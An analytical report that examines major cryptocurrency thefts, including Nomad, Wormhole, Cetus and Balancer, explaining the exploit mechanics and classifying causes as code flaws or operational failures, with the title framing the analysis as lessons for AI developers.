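# Major crypto thefts as evidence on operational and technical safeguards, and what they imply for AI developers

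## How cryptocurrency is held, how it is stolen, and how to classify the cause

Cryptocurrency is digital money whose ownership a network of computers records in a shared public ledger, the blockchain. Payments don't need a bank, so anyone who can produce the right digital signature can move the money. Thieves have taken nine-figure sums from the companies and programs that hold it, and in October 2026 they took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest exchange. After most of the big thefts, somebody publishes a post-mortem explaining what happened and why. Comparing these accounts helps to settle whether thieves took the money mostly through code flaws or through operational failures. A code flaw is an error in the program that controls the assets, which lets a thief take them without anyone's credentials. An operational failure is a failure in keys, devices, permissions, settings,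 suppliers, release procedure or monitoring. AI developers face a related choice when they divide effort between making models safe and running them safely.

### Keys, signatures and transfers

To hold cryptocurrency, a person first generates a private key, a very large random number that must stay secret. Software derives a public key from the private key, then derives a shorter address from the public key. The address works like an account number, and nobody can feasibly work back from it to the private key.

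To pay, the owner writes a transaction stating the amount, the sending address and the receiving address, and software combines it with the private key to compute a signature. Computers on the network check only that the signature fits the transaction, using the public key, and that the address has the funds. A transaction can therefore pass both checks even if a thief signed it with a copy of the key, or misled the owner about what it contained.

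*Crypto Asset Custody Basics for Retail Investors*, a staff bulletin from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, explains that a wallet holds keys rather than coins, and that nobody can change or replace a private key once it exists. This makes a leaked key much worse than a leaked password, which a bank customer can simply change. The owner of an exposed key can only try to move the money to a new address before the thief takes it.

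Confirmed transfers are hard to reverse because the network records transactions in a ledger of blocks, each containing a cryptographic fingerprint of the one before it. Altering an old payment would change its block's fingerprint and break the link to every later block, so anyone undoing the payment would have to rebuild the chain from that point faster than everyone else extends it. After a few more blocks, the recipient can treat the payment as final.

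There are exceptions. In 2016, most users of Ethereum, a large blockchain, adopted new software that returned about $50 million to the victims of a theft. More commonly, a company that issues a token keeps the power to freeze it. In *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened*, the analyst Donnelly (2026) counted $2.84 billion frozen after the Binance theft and another $3.33 billion that the attacker held in assets nobody can freeze.

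### Where the money sits

Most people let an exchange, a company that trades cryptocurrency for customers, control their keys. Customers see a balance in the exchange's database, but the SEC bulletin warns that the exchange may pool their assets. Exchanges typically split their holdings between cold wallets, whose keys stay on devices with no internet connection, and hot wallets, which are connected to the internet so that they can pay out automatically.

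Large exchanges can hardly avoid automating how they sign transactions. By Donnelly's figures, one Binance hot wallet has sent 18.9 million transactions, far more than any staff could approve by hand. Exchanges instead use a signing service, an internal system that signs transactions on their behalf. Deloitte Tohmatsu's *Cybersecurity Issues and Countermeasures in Crypto-Asset-Related Businesses* (2026), a study that Japan's financial regulator published, traces the path of a withdrawal. A front-end system takes the customer's request, another system turns it into an unsigned instruction, a signing program signs it, and the exchange broadcasts the result to the network. A thief can steal the key at the signing step, or alter the instruction before that step and let the exchange sign it as usual. Deloitte Tohmatsu found several thefts of the second kind, in which no key left its owner. Cold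 wallets are open to the same attack, because the transaction that reaches the offline device usually comes from an online computer.

Other money is held in smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that move assets by fixed rules. For example, a contract might lend to anyone who deposits enough collateral. Anyone can call a contract's public functions, so if an error in the rules makes it pay out too much, a thief can take the money using only their own key.

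Many contracts also have an owner who can change the rules. Developers often split the program in two, with one contract (the proxy) storing the address of a second that contains the rules. Anyone who can change that address can substitute new rules, including one that sends the whole balance to a thief. So even if a contract's code is perfect, its security can depend on how well a few people protect the keys that control upgrades.

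A coin cannot leave the blockchain that records it, so a bridge locks assets on one chain and issues or releases matching assets on another. The contract on the second chain cannot read the first, so it relies on a report that the deposit took place. This may be a message signed by a group of approved computers or a cryptographic proof that the contract checks itself. If an attacker forges the report, the bridge releases real assets without a matching deposit. *Biggest Crypto Hacks of All Time* (Khalil, 2026) ranks sixteen confirmed thefts of roughly $190 million or more, at least six of them from bridges or similar cross-chain systems. Khalil attributes this to bridges having a large locked pool, the checking of messages between chains and the power to upgrade all in one place.

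The usual defence against a single stolen key is a multisignature wallet, which pays out only when a set number of its keyholders approve, say three out of five. It works to the extent that compromising one keyholder does not help an attacker compromise the others. If one company runs the machines that hold four of the five keys, an intruder in that company can get enough keys to approve a payment. If all five people read the transaction off the same falsified web page, an intruder can trick them into approving a theft without taking any keys. Hardware signing devices should expose the deception, but many cannot display a smart contract call in readable form, so their users approve transactions they cannot fully inspect, a practice the industry calls blind signing.

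### The attackers

Investigators have not publicly identified the thieves in some of the large cases, including Wormhole and Cetus, but they have attributed several others to a state. The FBI blamed North Korea for the theft from the exchange Bybit within days, in *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025), and called the activity TraderTraitor. It has since named the same group for the thefts from KelpDAO and Binance, according to Greig's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). The name first referred to a family of fake trading applications containing malware, described in *TraderTraitor* (2022), a joint advisory from the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency (CISA) and the Treasury. The attackers sent large numbers of messages to employees of cryptocurrency companies, often system administrators or developers, offered them well-paid jobs, and persuaded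 them to install the applications. They sometimes finished their work inside the victim's network within a week of getting in. A later alert from the FBI, Japanese police (NPA) and the US Defense Department's Cyber Crime Center (DC3), *Cyberattack by North Korean Cyber Actors, TraderTraitor*, treats the group as part of the Lazarus Group, a better-known name for North Korean state hackers. These attributions may well be right, but the Bybit notice lists about fifty addresses without explaining how the FBI reached its conclusion. The causes of a theft can usually be worked out without knowing who did it.

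### How far to trust a post-mortem

The victim knows the most about what happened inside its own systems, but it also has the most to lose by disclosing it, because customers may leave or sue. It therefore has reason to emphasize the attacker's skill or a supplier's mistake, and to say little about a warning that its own staff ignored. It may also prefer to report a low figure. Khalil notes that the exchange BitMart put its 2021 loss at about $150 million, while an outside estimate reached $196 million, though a difference in prices or scope could account for some of the gap.

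Suppliers, in turn, are tempted to blame the way customers used the product, so a supplier's admission of fault deserves some weight. The Safe Ecosystem Foundation, the organization behind the wallet software that Bybit used, acknowledged that the attack came through a compromised machine belonging to one of its developers.

Hired investigators see logs and laptops that outsiders never will, but their client usually sets the scope and decides how much to publish. Blockchain analysts such as Elliptic and Chainalysis can follow the stolen money in detail without the victim's help, but the ledger does not show who opened a malicious attachment. They also sell tracing services, which may lead them to emphasize tracing over prevention. The same caution applies to Khalil, whose article recommends penetration tests and who writes for a security firm that sells them.

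The evidence is also better for code flaws than for operational failures. The transactions and the program's instructions are on the public ledger, so after a code flaw is exploited, a competent outsider can usually replay the theft and find the error. Outsiders cannot replay a phishing message, so for an operational failure the reader often has only the company's own account, and sometimes the company does not know what happened either.

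First accounts of a theft change because the company has to say something within hours, before anyone has examined most of the machines. Binance at first identified an engineer's compromised laptop as the source of the theft. Two days after the theft, its chief executive, Richard Teng, wrote that investigators had found "additional points of breach" and that the attacker had destroyed tools and traces, as Greig reported. A day earlier, Donnelly had stated without qualification that nobody stole Binance's keys and that the exchange's own systems signed the transfers. Donnelly may be right, but this was an outsider's early reading of a case in which the victim was still revising its own account. When accounts of a theft conflict, it is sensible to trust the ledger first, then the latest account from someone who had access to the machines.

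### Four questions for each theft

Published lists of thefts tend to give each one a single label, such as "phishing" or "contract vulnerability". The trouble is that such labels mix up the way in, the thing abused and the method of payment. Deloitte Tohmatsu, which sorts its cases by labels of this sort, notes that some attacks fit several. Four separate questions give a clearer record:

1. **How did the attacker get in?** Perhaps through a fake job offer or a supplier's laptop. For many code flaws there was nothing to get into, because the contract was open to everyone.
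2. **What gave the attacker authority over the money?** It could be a stolen key, a valid signature from a misled signer, the right to upgrade a contract, or simply a faulty rule in the code.
3. **Which existing safeguard failed?** This covers only protections the victim actually had, such as an audit (a review of the contract code by outside specialists) or a required number of approvals.
4. **What limited the loss?** Containment means whatever limits the loss once a theft has begun: a cap on withdrawals, a pause switch, a freeze by a token's issuer. Sometimes the only limit was the size of the wallet.

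In September 2025, the cryptocurrency platform SwissBorg lost about $42 million in assets it had staked, or locked up to help run a blockchain in return for a reward. Deloitte Tohmatsu classifies the case as a third-party vulnerability, which fairly describes the part played by Kiln, the company that ran the staking service, but leaves out SwissBorg's. The attacker got in through Kiln using an engineer's access token for the code-hosting site GitHub; how the attacker obtained the token remains unknown. Kiln's altered system then returned a transaction with an extra instruction that gave the attacker the right to withdraw, and SwissBorg's own signers authorized it on 31 August without checking what it contained. This approval step was the safeguard that failed. The attacker took only staked assets, but nothing stopped the withdrawal eight days later. A routine check of who held withdrawal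 rights during those eight days might have saved the money.

The words "technical" and "operational" have the same problem. Suppose a lending contract rounds a number the wrong way, so that a borrower can repeatedly withdraw slightly more than they put in. A researcher reports the error, and a developer writes the fix the next day. Releasing the fix requires signatures from three of five keyholders, but two are travelling and a third doesn't read the message. Nobody can pause the contract in the meantime. Three weeks later, a thief finds the same error and takes $40 million.

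People could correctly blame the loss on the bad code, since correct rounding would have left nothing to steal, or on the release procedure, since the fix had existed for almost three weeks. Real cases come close to this. Deloitte Tohmatsu describes how an attacker used an already known flaw to steal $20 million in 2024 from Sonne Finance, a lending service built on a copy of an older program called Compound v2.

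The rule for such cases is to record both causes and name the cheapest change that would have prevented the theft. In the invented example, a second audit might have caught the rounding error, but it would have required a large fee and some weeks of delay. A switch that lets any one keyholder pause the contract would have prevented the theft and cost very little. So the cheapest remedy is operational, even though the theft began with a code flaw.

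Deciding which safeguard was "cheapest" is a judgement, and hindsight makes it look easier than it was. The owners did not know in advance that they needed a pause switch rather than, for example, better laptops. A pause switch also adds a risk, since whoever steals its key can halt the service. The rule identifies what would have stopped one theft, but it doesn't show whether the same spending would have stopped the next one. Because a theft with two causes is counted under both, losses sorted by cause can add up to more than the amount stolen.

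### The ten thefts

All ten cases involved large losses and have public accounts detailed enough to answer most of the four questions. Nomad, Wormhole, Cetus and Balancer were included chiefly for their code flaws and the other six chiefly for operational failures, so that the selection covers both kinds of cause. The loss figures for Balancer come from Deloitte Tohmatsu, those for Bitget and Binance from Greig, and the rest from Khalil. All are approximate values at the time of the theft, before any recovery.

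| Theft | Date | What held the money | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wormhole | February 2022 | Bridge | $320 million |
| Ronin | March 2022 | Bridge | $620 million |
| Nomad | August 2022 | Bridge | $190 million |
| Bybit | February 2025 | Exchange cold wallet | $1.5 billion |
| Cetus | May 2025 | Trading contracts | $223 million |
| Balancer | November 2025 | Trading contracts | $121 million |
| Drift | April 2026 | Trading contracts | $285 million |
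| KelpDAO | April 2026 | Bridge | $292 million |
| Bitget | September 2026 | Exchange | $387 million |
| Binance | October 2026 | Exchange | $6.3 billion |

These ten cases are not a random sample, so their proportions do not show how common each cause is. The four code-flaw cases make up about 8 percent of the $10.2 billion total, but Binance alone makes up more than 60 percent, so adding or removing one exchange theft could change these shares substantially. Khalil's ranking contains five other thefts from 2022 onward that the ten leave out. Based on its descriptions, two of them (BSC Token Hub and Euler) came from faulty program logic and three (Mixin, DMM Bitcoin and WazirX) from failures outside it, so the omissions do not heavily favor either category. Balancer falls below Khalil's threshold but is included as an example of a code flaw.

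Requiring a good public account of each theft probably introduces a bias. Deloitte Tohmatsu took no case studies from its category of leaked private keys, because details of the leaks were often unknown. The ten cases similarly omit companies that lost a key and never found out how, or never disclosed it, and those losses would have counted as operational.

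## Nomad and Wormhole, 2022: bridge code flaws and how they were released

In two of the ten thefts, attackers used forged messages rather than stolen keys to make bridges pay out. Wormhole lost 120,000 ether, worth about $320 million, in February 2022, and Nomad lost about $190 million that August. How each theft worked is well established, but people still disagree about the cause, because the way the developers tested, reviewed and released their software contributed to both flaws being live.

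### How Nomad checked a message

Nomad moved tokens between Ethereum and several smaller blockchains, including Moonbeam. An Ethereum contract called Replica checked whether messages reporting deposits on the other chains were genuine.

Replica relied on a Merkle tree, which summarizes many messages in one short value. Software computes a fingerprint (a hash) of each message, then hashes the results in pairs, repeating this until only one hash, the root, is left. Changing any message changes the root. One of Nomad's programs signed each new root and posted it to Replica, which recorded when the root would start to count as valid. The delay gave other programs, called watchers, time to object to a false root.

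The security firm BlockSec, in *Attack Analysis* (2022), sets out the two steps of a withdrawal:

1. **Prove.** The user supplied the message and the neighbouring hashes needed to recompute the root. If the result matched a valid root, Replica recorded the message as proven.
2. **Process.** Replica looked up that record and, if it was in order, carried out the message.

### The upgrade of June 2022

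In the original version, the first step stored a mark meaning "proven" beside the message's hash, and the second step looked for exactly that mark. On 21 June 2022, Nomad released a new version in which the first step stored the root itself and the second step checked whether that root was valid.

This worked for messages that someone had proven. An unproven message had no stored root, and on Ethereum, looking up an entry that nobody has written returns zero rather than an error. Replica therefore checked whether zero was a valid root. It was, because Nomad had supplied zero as the starting root when it set up the contract, and the setup code approved any starting root by giving it a valid-from time of 1. Ethereum counts time in seconds from the start of 1970, so the waiting period for the zero root had ended decades earlier, and every unproven message passed the check.

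BlockSec compared the code before and after the upgrade and found that both versions approved zero as a trusted root. The approval had been harmless before the upgrade, because no real tree has a root of zero and the old second step never checked roots. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which later brought a consumer-protection case against Nomad's operator, also attributes the flaw to an existing setup entry interacting with the June update in its complaint, *In the Matter of Illusory Systems, Inc*. Someone who reviewed only the new code, or only the setup values, could therefore easily have missed the problem. Many accounts say instead that the upgrade itself made zero a trusted root, including Rekt's *Nomad Bridge*, from a website that chronicles crypto thefts, and gmhacker.eth's *Hack Analysis*, written for the bug-bounty platform Immunefi.

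### One forged withdrawal, then hundreds

The thefts began at 21:32 UTC on 1 August, according to *The Nomad Bridge Hack* (Behnke, 2022). Four transactions in the same block each took 100 wrapped bitcoin (Ethereum tokens that represent bitcoin), worth about $2.3 million per transaction. The security firm Halborn notes that the matching deposits on Moonbeam were only 0.01 wrapped bitcoin each.

The thief forged a message that would send 100 wrapped bitcoin to the thief's own address. It listed Moonbeam as its origin and Nomad's own bridge contract as its sender. The thief skipped the first step and submitted the message directly to the second. Replica confirmed that the message was meant for Ethereum, computed its hash, looked up the root stored for that hash and got zero. It then looked up the time from which a zero root was valid and got 1. The current time was later than 1, so Replica marked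 the message as processed and passed it to the contracts that released the tokens.

The "processed" mark prevented anyone from using the same message twice. But a message with a different recipient has a different hash, and Replica had no record of that hash, so the lookup returned zero again. Copycats only had to copy an earlier thief's transaction and replace the thief's address with their own. Many withdrew exactly $202,440 in the dollar-backed token USDC because that was the amount in the transaction they copied.

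Behnke counted 960 transactions containing 1,175 withdrawals. Rekt reports that the raid lasted two and a half hours. gmhacker.eth later showed that a single transaction could have drained the bridge's main tokens, using an 87-line program run on a copy of the blockchain. BlockSec found that an unproven message had gone through Replica around 31 July, so the ledger contained evidence of the flaw before the first theft.

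### What Nomad's auditor had said

The audit firm Quantstamp reviewed Nomad's code in the spring of 2022 and reported in June. Finding QSP-19 was that a user could go through the first step with a blank in place of a message's hash, and Replica would record it as proven, because unused places in a Merkle tree contain blanks. Quantstamp recommended rejecting blanks. Nomad's team replied that nobody could feasibly find a message whose hash was blank. That was true, but a user could submit a blank without having such a message. Rekt quotes the auditor's response: "We believe the Nomad team has misunderstood the issue."

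The thieves never used the first step, so rejecting blanks there would not have stopped them. Some accounts, such as Scallop's *Nomad Bridge Hack*, are therefore not quite right to treat QSP-19 as the flaw that the thieves used. Still, a team that had understood the finding might have checked how the rest of the contract handled zero, and the upgrade was the obvious place to look.

The audit also covered little of the code that went live. Tong, in *You Could Have Found the Nomad Hack*, reports Quantstamp's position that Nomad added the faulty code after the audit had begun. Tong compared the files and found that only 18.6 percent of the deployed Replica code had been audited. The FTC alleges that Nomad introduced the new code in response to the audit. If so, the audit led to changes that nobody outside the company reviewed. Tong works for an audit firm and Quantstamp had its own reputation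 to protect, so both had reason to blame unaudited code, but anyone can repeat the file comparison.

### How the Wormhole thief bypassed the signature check

Wormhole connects Solana, another large blockchain, with Ethereum and others. A group of approved computers, called guardians, watches for deposits and signs a message about each one. A program built into Solana verified these signatures. Later in the same transaction, Wormhole's own program on Solana read a system account that lists the transaction's instructions, to confirm that the verification had taken place.

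The sender of a transaction chose which account Wormhole's program would read, and the program did not check that it was the real system account. The thief supplied a fake account containing a record of a verification that had never happened. Wormhole's program accepted the record and approved a message that no guardian had signed. The thief then used that message to create 120,000 wrapped ether on Solana with no deposit behind them. According to CertiK's *Wormhole Bridge Exploit Incident Analysis*, the thief moved 10,000 ether to Ethereum two minutes later and another 80,000 about twenty minutes after that.

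*LLMs as Validators for Cross-Chain Bridges* (2026) describes a test bridge built with the same kind of weakness. The bridge accepted a fabricated list of instructions, while a version with the check added rejected it. The cryptography was sound in both. Automated tools might not have caught the Wormhole flaw. *SseRex* (2026), a paper about a bug-finding tool for Solana, reports that the general-purpose checks in three such tools, including its own, miss it because the vulnerable function did most of its other checks properly.

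### A fix in public before it was live

Halborn describes the function that Wormhole's developers were using as deprecated and insecure, meaning that Solana's developers had already advised against it. Omniatech's *Lessons from the Wormhole Exploit* says that Wormhole had not updated to the latest version of Solana's standard library, which performed the check that Wormhole's code lacked.

The Verge, a technology news site, reported on 3 February 2022 that the update that would have fixed the vulnerability dated from 13 January, almost three weeks before the theft. The update appeared in Wormhole's public code repository on 2 February, hours before the theft, while the live program was still running the old code. Wormhole announced on 3 February that it had patched the vulnerability. The timeline in *Wormhole Hack* (2022) puts this announcement about four hours after Wormhole first told users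 that it was down for "maintenance".

The same timeline suggests that the thief may have found the flaw by reading the repository's history. But nobody has publicly identified the thief, who could also have seen Solana's public warning about the old function and searched for programs that still used it. Wormhole's developers may not have known that the update closed a security hole. If they saw it as routine maintenance, they had no reason to hurry or to keep it private.

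Either way, publishing first was an avoidable risk. Developers can prepare a security fix in private, install it, and then publish the code. Outsiders can't inspect the change beforehand, which is a drawback for a project that asks people to trust its code rather than its staff. But an urgent fix only needs to stay secret until the new version is running.

### The four questions

| | Nomad | Wormhole |
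|---|---|---|
| How did the attacker get in? | No break-in needed; anyone could submit a message | No break-in needed; anyone could submit a transaction |
| What gave the attacker authority over the money? | A faulty rule that accepted unproven messages | A faulty rule that accepted a counterfeit record of a signature check |
| Which existing safeguard failed? | The audit, which covered little of the live code, and tests that used mostly valid messages | The guardians' signatures, which the thief bypassed |
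| What limited the loss? | Only the amount in the bridge | Nothing effective; the thief chose the amount |

Nomad also used watchers as a safeguard, and had advertised that any single honest watcher could prevent fraud. But watchers guarded against false roots, and the thieves never submitted a root, so the watchers had nothing to challenge.

### Code flaws or bad releases?

*Lessons Not Learned* (Ahmadvand, Dobaczewski and Bouzerand, 2026) classifies 72 bridge incidents by whether the bridge's code did what its developers intended. If it did not, the paper calls the case a code hack, and it puts both Nomad and Wormhole in that group. Both thefts also meet the definition of a code flaw used here.

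Other analyses blame a bad setting for the Nomad theft. Veridise's *Bridge misconfiguration vulnerability* identifies the setting as the choice of zero as the trusted root, and CertiK's *Nomad Bridge Exploit Incident Analysis* argues that a conventional audit would have struggled to find the bug because auditors usually assume that the setup values are correct. BlockSec's comparison counts against this view, since the bridge had run safely with the same setting until the code changed. CertiK also uses its argument about audits to promote its service for checking contracts after release.

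The case against Nomad's release procedure is stronger. According to the FTC, the company's tests mostly checked that the contract accepted valid messages. A test that it rejected unproven messages would have taken a few lines of code and exposed the flaw before the upgrade went live. The FTC also alleges that an engineer had warned the chief executive months earlier that a serious vulnerability had already reached the live system because of a lack of testing.

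No court has tested these allegations. Bloomberg Government's *Blockchain Firm Agrees to Pay Victims of Hack in FTC Settlement* (2025) notes that the operator neither admitted nor denied them. But the complaint quotes the company's internal messages. The public record also supports the central point, because a flaw that a very simple test would have caught was live for almost six weeks.

This reasoning could turn any code flaw into an operational failure, because every bug has escaped some test. It seems fair to blame the release procedure only when the developers left out a specific check that competent teams normally make. Nomad's missing test meets that standard. Wormhole's case is less clear. Failing to replace a function that its makers have warned against is a recognizable lapse, but teams often postpone library updates, and three weeks is not unusually long for an update that nobody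 has marked as urgent.

Nomad's response was also slow. The FTC alleges that the company learned of the theft from a social media user, that its lead engineers debated whether the screenshots were fake, and that it had to rely on an engineer on a plane, who exchanged snippets of code with a colleague by chat. Nomad had no switch to stop the bridge, although a senior engineer had proposed circuit breakers that anyone on the staff could trigger. It cut off Replica's authority over the bridge only after the money had gone. The four thefts in the first block came to about $9 million, so a pause within the first few minutes could have saved most of the $190 million. At Wormhole, a pause within twenty minutes would have stopped the thief from moving 80,000 of the 120,000 ether to Ethereum.

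An automatic check could have worked faster than any engineer. *Count of Monte Crypto* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2024) proposes comparing each withdrawal with its deposit and blocking any that pays out more than came in. This simple test identified every known attack in records of more than 20 million transactions, and it required no knowledge of the particular bug. The Nomad and Wormhole thieves both withdrew far more than anyone had deposited.

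Both thefts therefore count as code-flaw cases that also involved an operational failure. The easiest change that would have prevented the Nomad theft was adding the missing test. For Wormhole, it was installing the update in January, which would have worked however the thief learned of the flaw. Keeping the fix private until it was live would have helped only if the thief had learned of the flaw from the repository. Ahmadvand and colleagues list another upgrade flaw in the same bridge, caught after the theft, on 24 February 2022, before anyone lost money to it.

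### Who bore the losses

Wormhole's users got their money back almost at once. The thief ignored an offer of $10 million for returning the funds. On 3 February the trading firm Jump Crypto, whose parent group owned Wormhole, announced that it had replaced all 120,000 ether. A year later Jump took control of the online vaults where the thief had put some of the money and recovered about $140 million.

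Nomad had no such backer. Some people who had joined in said they did so to keep the money from thieves, and by mid-August 2022 they had returned more than $33 million. The FTC puts the total recovered at about $37.5 million and says users lost more than $100 million. In December 2025, the operator agreed to a settlement, subject to the Commission's final approval. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* says the company must run a security program, have outsiders assess it every two years for ten years, and return any recovered assets it still holds. The proposed order does not require it to replace the rest of what was stolen.

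## Cetus and Balancer, 2025: arithmetic errors in audited contracts

Cetus, the largest exchange on the Sui blockchain, lost about $223 million in May 2025. Balancer, one of the older exchanges on Ethereum, lost about $121 million that November. In both cases the thief exploited an arithmetic error in contracts that several audit firms had reviewed. Nobody stole a key or misled a signer, so better protection of credentials would not have prevented either theft. The two thefts are therefore the strongest recent cases for spending on technical safeguards.

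Both exchanges run on smart contracts that hold pools of tokens. People who deposit tokens own a share of the pool, and traders swap one token for another at a price the contract calculates from the pool's contents. The contracts calculate in whole numbers, and each number must fit in a fixed-size space. The Cetus error involved a number too big for its space, while the Balancer error involved numbers so small that rounding changed them by several percent.

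### How Cetus charged one unit for an enormous deposit

A five-digit odometer goes from 99,999 to 00,000 because it has no room for a sixth digit. Programmers call this an overflow, and in a financial program it can turn an enormous debt into a tiny one. An overflow check compares a number with a safe limit before the calculation and stops the program if the number is too large.

Cetus wrote its contracts in Move, a programming language that stops a program when an addition or multiplication overflows. *The Cetus AMM $200M Hack* (2025), by the security firm Dedaub, explains that Move does not do this for left shifts. A left shift moves every binary digit of a number to the left, which multiplies the number by a power of two, and discards any digits that no longer fit. Cetus's contract shifted a number by 64 places in a space of 256 binary digits, so the number had to be smaller than 2^192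 to avoid losing digits.

A shared mathematics library, integer-mate, contained a function to check this. Halborn explains that the function should have compared the number with 2^192 but used a much higher threshold, which works out to 2^256 − 2^192. That is close to the largest number the space can hold, so the function passed almost every number it should have rejected.

The contract relied on this function when it calculated deposits. A depositor at Cetus chooses a price range and an amount of liquidity, which determines their share of the pool within that range. The contract then calculates how many tokens they owe:

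deposit = L × (b − a) × 2^64 ÷ (a × b)

Here L is the liquidity, and a and b are the square roots of the lowest and highest prices in the range, stored as large whole numbers. Dedaub reconstructed the calculation from one of the thief's transactions:

1. The thief requested liquidity of about 2^113, or 10^34, in a range where b − a was about 2^79.
2. Multiplying these gave a number slightly larger than 2^192, and the faulty check let it through.
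3. The shift discarded the leading digit, leaving only a small remainder.
4. Dividing the remainder by a × b gave less than one unit, which the contract rounded up to 1.

With the same figures, the correct deposit is roughly 3 × 10^25 units. The contract charged one unit and credited the thief with the full amount of liquidity.

To profit from this, the thief first borrowed 10 million haSUI, a token that represents staked SUI, Sui's own coin. They borrowed it through a flash swap, which must be repaid within the same transaction. The thief used the loan to push down the pool's price, made the one-unit deposit, and withdrew the pool's tokens in several steps as if they had deposited the full amount. After repaying the loan, the thief kept about 5.7 million SUI from that attack and went on to drain other pools. Cetus described the same steps in its post-mortem as the outside analyst did.

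In early 2023, the auditor OtterSec found almost the same problem in a version of the code for another blockchain, Aptos, and reported that nothing checked the number before the shift. The developers added a check, but according to Dedaub, they introduced the wrong threshold when they moved the code to Sui a couple of months later.

Cetus accurately blamed a flaw in an open-source library, but this could suggest that someone else made the mistake, whereas Dedaub traces it to the team's own move to Sui. The Block's *Sui DEX Cetus says overlooked flaw in open-source library* also quotes Cetus denying that the theft was related to a different arithmetic warning in an earlier audit, which people on social media had taken for the cause.

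### Why rounding matters when balances are tiny

Early reports put Balancer's loss at $128 million. The company's later post-mortem gave $121.1 million, according to AMBCrypto's *Balancer recovers $45.7M after $121M hack*. Some estimates include losses from other projects that had copied Balancer's code.

The thief mainly attacked pools designed for assets that trade at a nearly fixed rate, such as ether and tokens that represent staked ether. Before calculating a swap, the contract multiplied each amount by an exchange rate to put the assets on the same scale, then dropped any fraction. Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025), writing for the security firm OpenZeppelin, give a rate of about 1.058 from one of the attacks. Applying it to different amounts shows why size matters:

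| Amount, in the token's smallest units | Exact result | After rounding down | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 17.988 | 17 | 5.5% |
| 50 | 52.907 | 52 | 1.7% |
| 17 million | 17,988,250.948 | 17,988,250 | 0.000005% |
| 17 billion | 17,988,250,947.730 | 17,988,250,947 | 0.000000004% |

The contract always loses less than one unit. This is negligible in a balance of billions, and one ether contains 10^18 units, so ordinary traders would never have noticed it. In a balance of only 17 units, the loss completely cancels the effect of the exchange rate.

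The rounding also went in the wrong direction. In the swaps the thief used, the trader chooses how much to withdraw and the contract calculates the payment. Certora had reviewed Balancer's code, and its *Breaking Down the Balancer Hack* (2025) explains that the contract should have rounded the withdrawal amount up, so that any error favoured the pool. Instead, the contract rounded down, so it handed over 17 units that counted as 17.988 at the exchange rate but charged for only 17.

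### How repeated swaps became a profit

The thief first had to make the balances tiny, and two features of Balancer made this possible. The pools traded their own shares alongside the other tokens, and a trader could run a batch of swaps and settle the difference at the end. The thief could therefore sell the pool shares that they did not yet own, in exchange for nearly all its tokens, and owe the shares until the end of the batch. Brener and colleagues report that this left about 100,000 units or fewer. The thief then repeated three swaps:

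1. Take out enough of one token to leave 18 units.
2. Take out 17 of the 18, underpaying because of the rounding.
3. Swap back in the other direction, so that the cycle could start again.

BlockSec's *In-Depth Analysis* (2025) describes an attack on another pool that used 25 of these cycles. The thief reduced the balance to 9 units and took 8. The contract should have scaled the 8 to 8.918, but it rounded the result down to 8.

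The underpayments were worth far less than a cent. They mattered because the contract calculated the price of a share by dividing its estimate of the pool's total value by the number of shares. Each underpayment lowered the estimate without changing the number of shares. Because so little was left in the pool, the price fell sharply, and the thief could then buy back the shares they owed at the reduced price.

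Suppose the thief sells borrowed shares for $10 million of tokens, and the repeated swaps cut the share price by 60 percent. Buying the same number of shares back costs $4 million. The thief returns the shares, the batch settles correctly, and $6 million is left over. The error was large only as a percentage of a tiny balance, but by lowering the share price it reduced the cost of repaying a debt of millions of dollars.

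The flaw was harmless at first. In the original pools of early 2021, the multiplier only adjusted for tokens with different numbers of decimal places, so multiplying by it left no fraction to drop. Balancer's developers noted in a code comment that there would be no rounding error unless someone replaced this multiplier. From July 2021, they added new kinds of pool that replaced it with one that included exchange rates. Nomad's bridge had failed in a similar way, after a later change made a previously safe setting dangerous.

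### What the auditors had examined

The thief attacked Balancer V2, which four firms had reviewed. Three of them, OpenZeppelin, Certora and Trail of Bits, published accounts of their work within days of the theft. *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025) is Trail of Bits' account. The record for Cetus comes from Dedaub.

| Audit | What the firm reviewed | The faulty component |
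|---|---|---|
| **Cetus** | | |
| OtterSec, early 2023 | Version for Aptos | In scope; OtterSec reported that the check was missing |
| OtterSec and MoveBit, after the move to Sui | Version for Sui | Both missed the new error; the library may have been out of scope |
| Zellic, April 2025 | Version for Sui | Missed; the library may have been out of scope |
| **Balancer** | | |
| OpenZeppelin, February–March 2021 | Original pools and the shared vault | Rounding function in scope, but harmless in those pools |
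| Trail of Bits, April 2021 | Early version of V2 | Flaw not yet present |
| OpenZeppelin, August–September 2021 | Changes to the original stable pools | Vulnerable pools out of scope |
| Trail of Bits, October 2021 | Linear pools, which shared the flaw | In scope; Trail of Bits reported it with "undetermined severity" |
| Certora, 2022 | Stable pools | Reviewed, but Certora's proofs did not cover rounding in swaps |
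| Trail of Bits, September 2022 | Composable stable pools, the main target in 2025 | Mathematics library out of scope |

Trail of Bits came closest to preventing the Balancer theft. In October 2021, its reviewers could not tell whether anyone could profit from the rounding, so they left its severity undetermined. They recommended checking the rounding direction of every calculation with fuzz testing, in which a program tries huge numbers of random inputs. The firm now says the thief used the vulnerability it had reported. It is unclear how far Balancer followed the recommendation.

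The limited scope of the 2022 review may not fully explain why Trail of Bits missed the problem, because Brener and colleagues, like BlockSec, locate the bad rounding in the step that scales the amounts, before the contract passes them to the excluded library. But a reviewer who could not examine the library would have struggled to see what a slightly wrong amount did there.

Readers can easily check OpenZeppelin's claim that the flaw was out of scope, because the firm lists the exact code versions it reviewed and the dates Balancer added the vulnerable pools. Certora admits that the properties it proved were too weak to catch the error. It had shown, for example, that nobody could create shares without adding assets, but it had not tested whether someone could profit by swapping a token back and forth.

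Audits can therefore fail for reasons besides narrow scope. An auditor can see an error without recognizing its consequences, or prove something true that doesn't rule out the theft. And, as at Nomad, an audit of one version provides little evidence about the next. OtterSec's finding led Cetus to add a check on Aptos, but the rewritten version on Sui needed auditing most.

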